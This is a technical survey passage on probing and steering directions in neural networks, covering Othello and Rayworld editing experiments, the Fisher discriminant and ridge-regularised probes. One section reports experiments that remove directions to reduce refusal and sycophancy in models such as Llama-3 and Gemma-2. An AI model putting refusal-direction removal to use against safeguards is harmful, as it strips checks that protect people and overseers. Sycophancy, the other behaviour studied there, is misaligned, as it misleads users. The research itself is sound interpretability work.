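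Measuring the real output doesn't remove every problem. Makelov and colleagues show how an interchange can have exactly the predicted effect on the output along a direction that the model never uses. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. From an input x it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

Only the third value passes the number from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and the second is always 0, though it could affect the output.

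Now take the direction that combines the first two, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), and exchange the component along it. Let the input be 1 and the other input be 5. Their states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), with components 1/√2 and 5/√2. The edited state is

(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2)(1/√2, 1/√2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The interchange has worked perfectly, although the third value still holds the original 1. The difference between the inputs came from the first value, and the edit transferred it to the second, which is never 2 on a real input.

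Something similar happened in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go to a shop and John then gives something to somebody. The right ending is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the order of the names, and trained it on the outcomes of interchange tests. They searched inside the MLP of layer 8, a block that processes each token separately. Earlier work had found that this block matters little for the task. They mainly measured what share of the model's preference for the right name the interchange removed. A score above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average after the interchange.

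Changing the direction in the MLP had a large effect, scoring 46.7%, but exchanging the MLP's entire state scored −8%, which means it had none of the intended effect. The MLP's state has 3,072 entries but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the state cannot affect anything later. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions lowered its score to 13.5%. A direction in the main stream of activations between layers scored 140.7%, and still scored 127.5% after the same treatment.

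Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" for these cases and regard them as facts about how networks spread information over many entries. They point out that the interchange along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one component can matter even if changing it alone does not reverse the answer.

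In their reply, Wu and colleagues also argue that the stripping test would reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the copying network, the direction for the third value alone is (0, 0, 1), which becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2) after removing the part that cannot affect the output. They calculate that an interchange along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the interchange formula assumes a direction of length one. Rescaling the remainder to that length gives 5 again, and the same is true for the misleading direction. The copying network therefore can't show whether the stripping test works, because its output is a single number and only one direction in the hidden layer affects it.

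Wu and colleagues' stronger argument is that a direction the model really uses may overlap with dimensions that have no effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the copying network would make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. Their comparison with the whole MLP is the better reason to distrust the direction in GPT-2, because it does not depend on the choice of axes within the MLP.

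### Decoding and editing an Othello board

Board games are useful for testing edits because the rules determine what effect each edit should have. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the mover's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. The model learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, even though there are far too many possible games to memorise.

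*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues used small neural networks as probes to decode the board from the model's latent state. They then changed the latent state until the probes indicated a different board, and the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on that board. This is much better evidence than Wang and Gao's that the model uses what the probe found, because the rules of the game provide a way to check the result without the probe.

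Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg studied the same model, which has eight layers and a latent state of 512 entries per token, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They labelled each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe was enough to decode the board, and adding a direction was enough to edit it. Black discs are "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next, so a probe for "black" would have to combine ownership with whose turn it is.

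Also in 2023, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that in late layers, and in models with few layers, probes could accurately recover the board but edits had little effect. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching their latent states to the board without supervision. This does not answer Hazineh and colleagues' objection, because accurate decoding does not show whether a model uses the board information.

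### One network, several worlds

To test when editing works, Brodjian and colleagues trained the same transformer architecture on different environments. Each model has eight layers, 512 entries per latent state and about 25 million parameters. Only the input and output layers differ between Othello and their second environment, Rayworld. All the models came close to the best possible predictions, so poor training can't explain a failed edit.

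They made three simpler versions of Othello:

- **Adjacent placement with flips.** A player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour, and enclosed discs still flip.
- **Adjacent placement without flips.** The placement rule is the same, but a disc never changes colour.
- **Standard placement without flips.** Every game then fills the same chequerboard in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour.

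In Rayworld, two discs move in straight lines at constant speed across a flat area. An observer sends out 128 rays (fewer in other versions), and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or 0 if it hits nothing. The model receives only these rows of 128 numbers and predicts the next row. The true state of the world is eight numbers, which give the position and velocity of each disc.

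In Othello, an edit changes the colour of one disc after 20 moves. In Rayworld, an edit moves one disc to a random free position. Three methods, called editors, turn the desired world state s* into a latent edit.

**Pseudoinverse injection** uses a linear probe with weights W and constants b:

h′ = h + αW⁺(s* − (Wh + b))

The bracket is the gap between the desired state and the probe's current reading. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, converts that gap into the smallest change to the latent state that closes it when α is 1. For a single property with weights (2, 0), the smallest change that raises the reading by 4 is (2, 0), since 2 × 2 = 4.

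**Gradient steering** uses a probe with one hidden layer. It takes 100 small steps of the form

h ← h − η∇L(f(h), s*)

where f(h) is the probe's reading, L measures how far it is from s*, and ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest. η sets the size of each step. The researchers repeat the procedure at later layers.

**The inverse map** makes no use of a probe. A small neural network g learns to predict the latent state from the world state, and the edit overwrites the model's state at one layer:

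h′ = g(s*)

No editor was trained on the outputs that its edits should produce.

Two scores compare the edited prediction with what the rules of the environment say should follow. The Edit Index covers only the part of the output that the edit ought to change:

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

Here d_old is the prediction's distance from the correct output for the unedited world, and d_new is its distance from the correct output for the edited world. If d_old is 0.3 and d_new is 0.1, the index is 0.5. The index is −1 when the prediction matches the correct output for the unedited world and +1 when it matches the one for the edited world.

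Edit Fidelity covers the whole output, so it reflects side effects. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the edited prediction's error to the unedited prediction's error, both measured against the edited world. An edit that cuts the error from 0.8 to 0.2 has a fidelity of 0.75, and one that leaves the error unchanged has a fidelity of 0. Brodjian and colleagues count an editor as successful if its index is at least 0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

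The table gives the index followed by the fidelity. Probe skill is the share of a trivial predictor's error that the linear probe removes, which equals R² for positions and velocities.

| Environment | Probe skill | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard | 0.975 | +0.82, 0.70 | +0.83, 0.72 | +0.81, 0.62 |
| Othello, adjacent with flips | 0.947 | +0.35, 0.17 | −0.06, 0.21 | +0.66, 0.49 |
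| Othello, adjacent without flips | 0.988 | −0.23, 0.19 | −0.96, −0.01 | −0.03, 0.26 |
| Othello, standard without flips | 1.000 | −0.95, 0.00 | −0.97, −0.01 | −0.93, −0.01 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10, 0.04 | −0.16, 0.04 | +0.59, 0.66 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.850 | +0.14, 0.15 | −0.10, 0.14 | +0.81, 0.77 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays, position in 14 bins | 0.926 | +0.51, 0.30 | +0.60, 0.54 | +0.91, 0.75 |

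The board that the probe decoded most accurately was the hardest to edit. On that board, a disc's square determines its colour, so a probe can recover the whole board from the list of moves, and it scored 1.000 even on an untrained network. A separate representation of colour would be redundant. On standard Othello, a linear probe scored 0.792 on the moves alone and 0.577 on an untrained network, so training added something to the latent state. Checking the baselines from the previous section would have given a warning that the first board might be hard to edit.

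They would not have been enough in Rayworld. In one version, each disc fades smoothly towards its edge, which makes position easier to read. Training raised the linear probe's skill from 0.62 to 0.96, but pseudoinverse injection still failed, with an index of −0.09.

Some of the Othello edits target boards that no game could produce. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the failures, since edits on standard Othello worked about equally well for possible and impossible boards. In the game with adjacent placement and no flips, an inverse map fitted to move 20 alone succeeded on impossible boards, with an index of +0.86. The same map failed one move later, when it was the other player's turn. The model does use colour in this game, but not in a form that one map can set at every step.

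### Why does steering fail in Rayworld?

At α = 1, pseudoinverse injection makes the linear probe's output match the desired positions exactly, but the disc in the predicted row barely moves. This edit would be a complete success by the measure that Wang and Gao used.

Brodjian and colleagues looked for the reason by editing at different layers. In standard Othello, edits with the inverse map worked only when made right after the fourth or fifth layer, although a probe could still decode the board at the last layer. They then blocked attention to earlier moves in the later layers. Blocking it in the last two layers barely affected the predictions, but blocking it from the fifth layer onwards clearly worsened them. The model seems to assemble the board by about the fifth layer and compute the legal moves from it. If so, a later edit changes a board representation that the model has already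 used, which would also explain why Hazineh and colleagues' edits failed in late layers.

The Rayworld model showed no such stage. When the researchers passed its intermediate states directly to the output layer, a rough version of the next row appeared after three layers and most of the final version after five. They suggest that the early layers shift the recent rows along and the later layers refine the result. A probe can infer a disc's position from this unfinished picture, but the model may never compute the picture from a position. In that case, there is no reason to expect that changing the inferred position would move the disc.

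On this account, the inverse map succeeds because it writes an approximation of the unfinished picture. Its edits began to work at the depth where the rough picture appears. At the layer where it worked best, the map explained only 34% of the variation in the latent state, so most of that variation seems to matter little for the next row. The map reached an index of +0.59, compared with +0.33 for averaging the stored states of the ten most similar training examples, so it was not just retrieving examples.

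A better edit is clearly possible, because the index reached +0.91 when the researchers ran the model on a full history of the edited world and copied the resulting state across.

The results with bins support the same explanation. The researchers replaced the coordinates with bins, which are categories for which rays a disc covers and how many, so the probe's target described the picture instead of the world behind it. Both probe-based editors then succeeded at 5 rays. At 8 rays, gradient steering scored −0.07 with coordinates, between +0.35 and +0.39 with evenly spaced bins that ignore the rays, and +0.59 with bins that follow the rays. A good part of the gain therefore comes from using categories, and the rest comes from matching them to the picture.

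Brodjian and colleagues relate the difference between the environments to the causal state, the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible prediction. In Othello, the legal moves depend on earlier moves only through the board and the player to move, so computing the board helps a model predict them. In Rayworld, recent rows may be enough to predict the next one. Training only for prediction does not reward a model for keeping distinctions that do not affect its predictions.

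One test of this idea changed the observer's viewpoint at every step. The model had to form its latent state before it received the next viewpoint, and to predict the next row from that state alone. To work for every viewpoint, the state has to contain more information about where the discs are. With 8 rays, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for pseudoinverse injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. The gain disappeared when the model could look back at the whole history after learning the viewpoint.

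This experiment is the best support for the explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the result changed as expected. But with 128 rays, the scores reached only +0.20 and +0.14, well below the threshold for success. All the models are transformers of the same depth, and the scores cover only the next prediction. In a small test on standard Rayworld, the effect of a successful edit had largely disappeared one step later, because the model went back to the original history.

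### Removing directions from safety probes

The three editors all write a desired value into the latent state, so they test sufficiency. A developer who wants to suppress a behaviour by removing a direction needs evidence that the direction is necessary for it. In 2026, an independent researcher compared three uses of a direction: detecting a behaviour, steering it, and reducing it by removing the direction. The behaviours were refusing requests and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each direction came from either the mean difference or logistic regression.

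Steering worked in every reported case, with a larger push producing a larger change. Removal did not:

| Model and behaviour | Removing the mean difference | Removing the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Worked | Worked |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusals rose by 3 points | Worked |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Worked | No clear effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

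According to the account, every direction also detected its behaviour, with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on new examples, but it also lists an AUROC of 0.49 for the mean difference on Mistral, which is no better than guessing. The failures on Gemma and on Llama's sycophancy are therefore more informative than the Mistral result, because in those cases the directions detected and steered the behaviour well.

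The proposed explanation is a confound. If refused requests also tend to be longer or more formal, the mean difference combines refusal with length or formality, and removing it may delete mostly the confound and leave refusal intact. To test this, the researcher found the direction along which examples within each group varied most, removed that direction, and recomputed the mean difference. On Gemma, removing the recomputed mean difference cut refusals by 17 points.

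The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. Between the original and corrected directions, it was 0.54 on Gemma, 0.12 on Mistral, and at least 0.92 for both behaviours on Llama. The researcher proposes using the original direction when the cosine is at least 0.80 and the corrected one otherwise. A removal test would then confirm that the behaviour changes by more than chance.

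This rule was right in all 22 cases, identifying 17 directions that worked and flagging the other five. But the researcher chose the threshold using those same cases, so the score is weak evidence of how the rule would do on new models. The experiments cover only two behaviours. A removal can also fail because later layers restored the missing signal, in which case the flag would be a false alarm.

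The proposal includes repeating the test at every checkpoint, because further training can change what a direction does. Anthropic's 2026 system card for the language model Claude Mythos Preview reported that the causal effects of individual features "often changed over the course of post-training", the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. This made it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to a feature just because the feature had become more or less active. A companion experiment by the independent researcher also found that, after fine-tuning, how well a direction worked for detection no longer matched how well it worked for removal. A developer who tests a direction and then trains the model further would have to retest the direction's effect on outputs, even if the probe's AUROC has stayed the same.

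## Why is the best direction for reading often the wrong one for steering?

Several of the failed edits in the previous section pushed the latent state along a probe's weights. Those weights are fitted to tell two groups of latent states apart. Turning a state of one group into a state of the other can require a quite different vector, even if the probe is fitted perfectly and the data contain no confound.

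### The best linear reader

Let Δ be the mean difference. A probe with weights w gives the two groups average scores that differ by w·Δ. Within each group, the scores have variance wᵀΣw. Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much each entry varies among examples of the same group and how strongly each pair of entries varies together. A good reader has a large gap relative to the spread:

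d = w·Δ / √(wᵀΣw)

To maximise d, hold the spread at 1 and widen the gap. At the maximum, no small change to w can widen the gap without also changing the spread, which requires Σw to be parallel to Δ. Solving for w gives, up to scale,

w = Σ⁻¹Δ

This is the Fisher discriminant. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, its AUROC is Φ(d/√2), the highest possible for any score, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

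Take a face generator with two-number latent states. Faces without glasses average (0, 0) and faces with glasses average (1, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each group, both entries have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. The first entry might respond to glasses and lighting, and the second to lighting alone. The discriminant is then

Σ⁻¹Δ = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

which points along (1, −0.9), 42 degrees away from the mean difference.

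Reading along the mean difference gives d = 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. With the weights (1, −0.9), the gap is still 1, but the variance of the score falls to 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19, which raises d to 2.29 and the AUROC to 0.95. The whole gain comes from using the second entry, on which the two groups do not differ. For example, if a face has the state (1.5, 2), its first entry is well above the halfway threshold of 0.5, which suggests glasses. But when the second entry is 2, lighting alone would put the first at about 1.8. The discriminant's score is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, so it predicts no glasses.

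Adding one unit of the discriminant to a state changes it by (0.74, −0.67), which raises the entry for glasses but also has the unwanted effect of lowering the entry for lighting. Real states seldom move this way, because their two entries tend to rise and fall together. The standard deviation along the discriminant is only 0.32, so one unit is about three standard deviations, compared with one standard deviation along the mean difference. If the later layers draw glasses from the first entry alone, a step along the discriminant affects the glasses less than an equal step along the mean difference, and it also changes the lighting.

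Which direction steers better depends on what the later layers compute, so it takes an experiment to find out. The algebra doesn't prove that the mean difference always steers better. For example, the later layers might themselves correct for lighting and draw glasses according to the first entry minus 0.9 times the second. One unit along the discriminant would then change that quantity by 1.35, while one unit along the mean difference would change it by only 1.

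### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when decoding brain activity from many sensors at once. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue. The surgeon needs to know where a process originates, and a decoder's weights can mislead about that. The weights form a filter, which extracts a signal from the sensors, while a pattern describes how the signal shows up across them. A filter can put a large weight on a sensor that records only noise, because doing so helps cancel noise in other sensors.

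To convert a linear filter into a pattern, one multiplies it by the covariance of the data:

pattern = Σₕw

where Σₕ is the covariance of all the examples, both groups together. *An Examination of Task-Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses this conversion on classifiers of brain scans, for example, because its authors wanted to interpret the connections that the classifiers relied on.

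If half the faces wear glasses, the variance of the first entry across all faces is 1.25. Multiplying the filter (1, −0.9) by Σₕ gives (1.25 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.44, 0), which is parallel to the mean difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that the pattern of the Fisher discriminant is always the mean difference. The inverse map that worked in Rayworld is also a pattern, since it predicts the latent state from the property.

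### A comparison on 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of detecting and steering concepts in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with 144 training examples each. The mean difference and a trained linear probe detected the concepts about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940.

For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction, and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and used the other half for scoring. The mean difference scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098.

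The study also tested features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break latent states into many features without using labels. Choosing the feature with the highest AUROC for each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157. ReFT-r1, a method trained for both detection and steering, scored 0.543 on steering. Putting an instruction in the prompt scored 0.894, so steering was a poor way to control these models. That matters less for a check, where the aim is to test a direction rather than to get the best text.

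The detection task was easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914. The probe and the mean difference may not tie on properties that are less evident from word choice. The comparison also covers only two directions, and the best direction for either purpose could lie between them.

### From the discriminant to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker, who work at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, tested the directions in between. They used the family

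w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, scaled to length one

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets how much the formula discounts the covariance. In the face example, λ = 1 gives the direction (1, −0.45) and an AUROC of 0.87. As λ grows, the direction turns into the mean difference. Some λ above zero is necessary in practice, because a latent state has thousands of entries and Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than entries. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry.

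They tested 14 directions from this family in each of three language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers from the TruthfulQA dataset and measured how much steering widened the model's preference for the true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They gave the model the start of a review, followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering shifted its predictions towards positive words.

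A longer push usually has a larger effect, so a fair comparison has to fix what each direction may cost. Sadeghi and Becker set a side-effect budget on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. They measured how far the edit moved the model's prediction of the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σₜ p(t) ln[p(t) / q(t)]

Here the sum runs over all tokens t, p(t) is the token's probability without the edit, and q(t) is its probability with it. The side effect is the average over the sentences. They then compared all directions at strengths that gave the same side effect, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) depending on the model and property. Changing an even choice between two tokens to 53% and 47% gives a KL of about 0.002 nats, so these edits change the probabilities only slightly.

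The best directions for reading were near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. Gemma is the most extreme case. Its mean difference for truthfulness steers the model even though its AUROC is 0.60, barely above chance.

A simple calculation accounts for much of this. It assumes that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour. At λ = τ, the cosine between the direction and the mean difference is 0.25 to 0.46, so most of the push would have no effect. The budget allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as one along the mean difference, which is too little to compensate. For truthfulness in Qwen, the calculation predicts 33% of the mean difference's effect, and the measured value was 25%. It correctly located the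 peak of the steering curve in all six combinations of model and property, but its estimates of the size of the effects in Gemma were well off.

To see whether the result depended on the layer, Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and property. For each combination, they found the directions that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one for reading, and those that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one for steering. The steering group was closer than the reading group to the mean difference in 59 cases, and in 55 of those the two groups did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

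The exact position of the best steering direction is much less stable. In the main experiment, the texts used to fit the directions differed from the prompts used for steering, while a second experiment matched the two more closely. The table compares the experiments, with the effect of the mean difference set to 1. The last two columns show results for an intermediate direction chosen on one set of examples and tested on another.

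| Property and model | Direction at λ = τ, main texts | Direction at λ = τ, matched texts | Chosen direction, main texts | Chosen direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
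| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With the main texts, an intermediate direction steered sentiment better than the mean difference in every model, but with matched texts that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma. The 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma arose mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds. In that one case, even the direction at λ = τ steered better than the mean difference. The advantage of intermediate directions also varied with the layer and with whether the edit added the direction or rotated the state towards it.

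The study is good evidence that reading and steering work best with directions from different parts of the family, but weak evidence for any particular setting of λ. It measures shifts in likelihood, so it doesn't show how often a final answer would change. The budget limits side effects only on the next token of unrelated sentences, so two directions with equal side effects there might disturb the task itself by different amounts.

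### Moving a direction to another model

A direction also has to be converted differently for reading than for steering when it is moved from one model to another. Suppose models A and B have the same two-number latent states, except that the first number is twice as large in B. Steering A by adding (1, 1) to its state is then equivalent to adding (2, 1) in B. But a probe that reads A with weights (1, 1) needs weights (0.5, 1) in B to give the same scores.

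Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the three models on neutral text and used them to transfer probes and mean differences, with a different rule for each. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own, a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. Probes transferred into Gemma by the rule for mean differences lost almost all their accuracy.

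The 12 comparisons all come from the same three models, so they are far from independent. AUROC also has an upper limit, which makes the transferred probes look better. On a scale without that limit, the probes were ahead in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Part of the loss in steering may also come from the maps, since they fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much worse than neutral text.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

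Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards abstaining on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a dataset of short factual questions. Each model answered every question once with its most likely answer and five times with some randomness, and could always reply "I don't know". When all six answers were wrong, the error counted as uncertain if at most two of the five random answers matched the most likely one, and as confident if at least four did.

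The steering direction was the mean difference between questions where none of the six answers was correct and questions where at least one was. The models declined to answer most questions, so this direction mainly separates questions a model would decline from those it would get right. The table shows how many more answers became abstentions, in percentage points.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors | Correct answers |
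|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +44 | +7 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen | +30 | +9 | +4 | +3 |
| Gemma | +18 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The comparison with a random direction that has the same side effect shows that the direction matters. But random pushes also moved uncertain errors more than confident ones, so part of the difference between the two kinds of error arises because any disturbance can easily change an uncertain answer. Where a correct answer was within reach, steering rarely produced it, correcting 11%, 3% and 3% of such errors in the three models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for random directions.

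For this property, the gap between the two directions was small. Steering with the best direction for reading raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points in Llama, compared with 44 for the mean difference. The two performed about equally well in Qwen and Gemma.

A probe can also be used to select which questions to steer, with the mean difference as the steering direction. When both approaches lost the same number of correct answers, steering only the flagged questions gave more abstentions on uncertain errors than steering all of them: 29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma. Selecting questions by the model's uncertainty about its first token worked better than the probe in Llama and worse in Qwen, so it isn't clear that the selection needs a probe.

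### Why unregularised probes load on quiet directions

The Fisher discriminant makes sense of a perfect probe, fitted with the true covariance. Real probes have a further problem, which Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive for probes that predict a quantity. They describe the latent states by their principal components, a set of axes along which the states vary without correlation. Ridge regression then gives each axis the weight

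weight = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the position on the axis and the target, variance is how much the states vary along the axis, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares, regression without a penalty.

For example, a dataset might have 10,000 examples and a target with variance 1. One axis has variance 4 and covariance 0.8 with the target, so its unpenalised weight is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. Another axis has variance 0.000001 and is unrelated to the target, but in a sample this size, chance alone typically gives it a covariance of about 0.00001 with the target. Dividing by its variance gives a weight of 10, fifty times that of the useful axis. A penalty with λ/n = 0.01 leaves the useful weight almost unchanged and cuts the spurious one to 0.001.

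With yes-or-no labels coded as 1 and 0, ridge regression gives exactly the family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker studied, and a heavier penalty turns the probe towards the mean difference. An axis that has no covariance with the target still gets a weight of zero, however much it varies, so the penalty doesn't simply favour the axes that vary most.

To find out which penalty gives a direction that the model uses, Emneby and colleagues needed a yardstick that did not depend on decoding. They used distributed alignment search (DAS):

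1. Start from a random direction.
2. Perform an interchange along it with another input.
3. Compare the model's output with the output that the other input's value should produce.
4. Adjust the direction to reduce the error, and repeat.

One test used a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, and the correct prediction for any set of these probabilities is known exactly. The other test used Llama-2-7B and the birth years of 8,000 people. Each prompt ended with a person's name and "was born in 19", and the researchers recorded the decade the model predicted. After an interchange, the predicted decade should match the other person's.

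In the table, both errors are mean squared errors, and the last column is the angle to the direction that DAS found (or the plane, in the small transformer).

| Model and method | Decoding error | Error after the edit | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, no penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
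| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The probes without a penalty were the best at decoding and the worst at steering. In Llama, the error after editing with them was 13.7, the same as with no edit. The ridge probes came close to DAS, even though they were fitted without any information about the effect of an edit.

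Testing on new examples would have revealed the unpenalised probe's flaw in Llama, where its decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The same test would not have revealed it in the small transformer. The unpenalised probe decoded new sequences there about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but edits along the unpenalised probe's directions did nothing. Its weights in the main experiment can't be due to chance either, because the data contained every possible sequence of up to eight tokens. Some quiet axes evidently have a small but real covariance with the belief, and the model does not use this covariance.

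Emneby and colleagues also checked whether the useless axes might work in combination. They used DAS to search among the 100 axes with the largest weights in the unpenalised Llama probe and found no direction with a notable effect.

The agreement between ridge and DAS is the most persuasive part of the study, because the two methods fit their directions to different goals. The agreement isn't fully independent, though, because the researchers chose the ridge penalty by its effect on the output, using the same data as for the final scores. DAS is also an imperfect standard, since Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction in GPT-2 came from training on interchange outcomes too. Emneby and colleagues reduce this risk by copying only values that occur on real inputs, but copying such a value along one direction can still produce a state that no real input would, as it did in the copying network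 of the previous section.

The control over Llama was also modest. An error of 7.1 corresponds to a typical miss of 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without any edit. The researchers tested only one large language model, and their theory covers continuous targets, whereas most probes predict yes-or-no labels with logistic regression. The results show that probes without a penalty are prone to picking useless directions, but adding a penalty may not be enough to find useful ones.

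### What do the later layers respond to?

Both studies infer from outputs what the later layers ignore. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure it directly. They ask how much a small edit raises the probability of the words that express a concept, and they split the answer into three factors:

change in probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

**Capacity** is how strongly the edit changes the model's output scores for tokens in general. **Responsiveness** is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's words before the edit. It is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and about 0.1 when P is 0.01. **Alignment** is the correlation between how much each token's score changes and whether the token is on the concept's word list, so a negative alignment means that the edit suppresses the concept.

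The effect of an edit depends on the context. For example, an edit that raises the score of "green" by 0.2 and leaves the other scores unchanged would raise the word's probability from 0.50 to 0.55 in one context, but only from 0.010 to 0.012 in another.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the latent state's dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. Mean-difference directions had 26.4% more capacity than directions from linear probes. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it.

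In one of their examples, a model receives the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and is steered towards "green". The final token has more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment is only 0.14. At the word "green", seven tokens earlier, the alignment is 0.88, and the estimated effect of an edit is 3.2 times as large as at the final token. A direction can therefore fail at one token and work at another in the same text.

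They then restricted linear probes to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for each concept. The median steering score rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, while detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. This supports the explanation that ordinary probes put weight on features that predict the concept but that the later layers barely use. The restricted probe is less useful as a steering method, since it often did only about as well as the mean difference, which needs no such analysis.

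### Choosing the two directions for a check

A check needs one direction for reading and another for editing. For reading, a researcher can choose the probe penalty that gives the best AUROC on new examples. For editing, the candidates should include the mean difference and several directions between it and the probe, all computed from the same kind of text and at the same token position as the planned edit. The researcher then scales the candidates until their side effects are equal and keeps the one that best produces the predicted change in a reference measurement. The comparison should also include a random direction with the same side effect, because any push can change an uncertain answer.

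The angle between two directions is a poor substitute for this test. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B when a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's, for example over whether to answer in JSON or plain text. A single probe fitted on four kinds of conflict together steered worse than the average of four separate probes, although the two directions were close. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the directions for detecting made-up names and for acting on them were nearly at right angles in one model (cosine 0.20), yet that model still declined by default to answer questions about such names.

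If pushing along a probe's weights has no effect, the model may still use the property along another direction. For example, the small transformer clearly relied on its beliefs about the hidden states, yet edits with the unpenalised probe barely changed its predictions.

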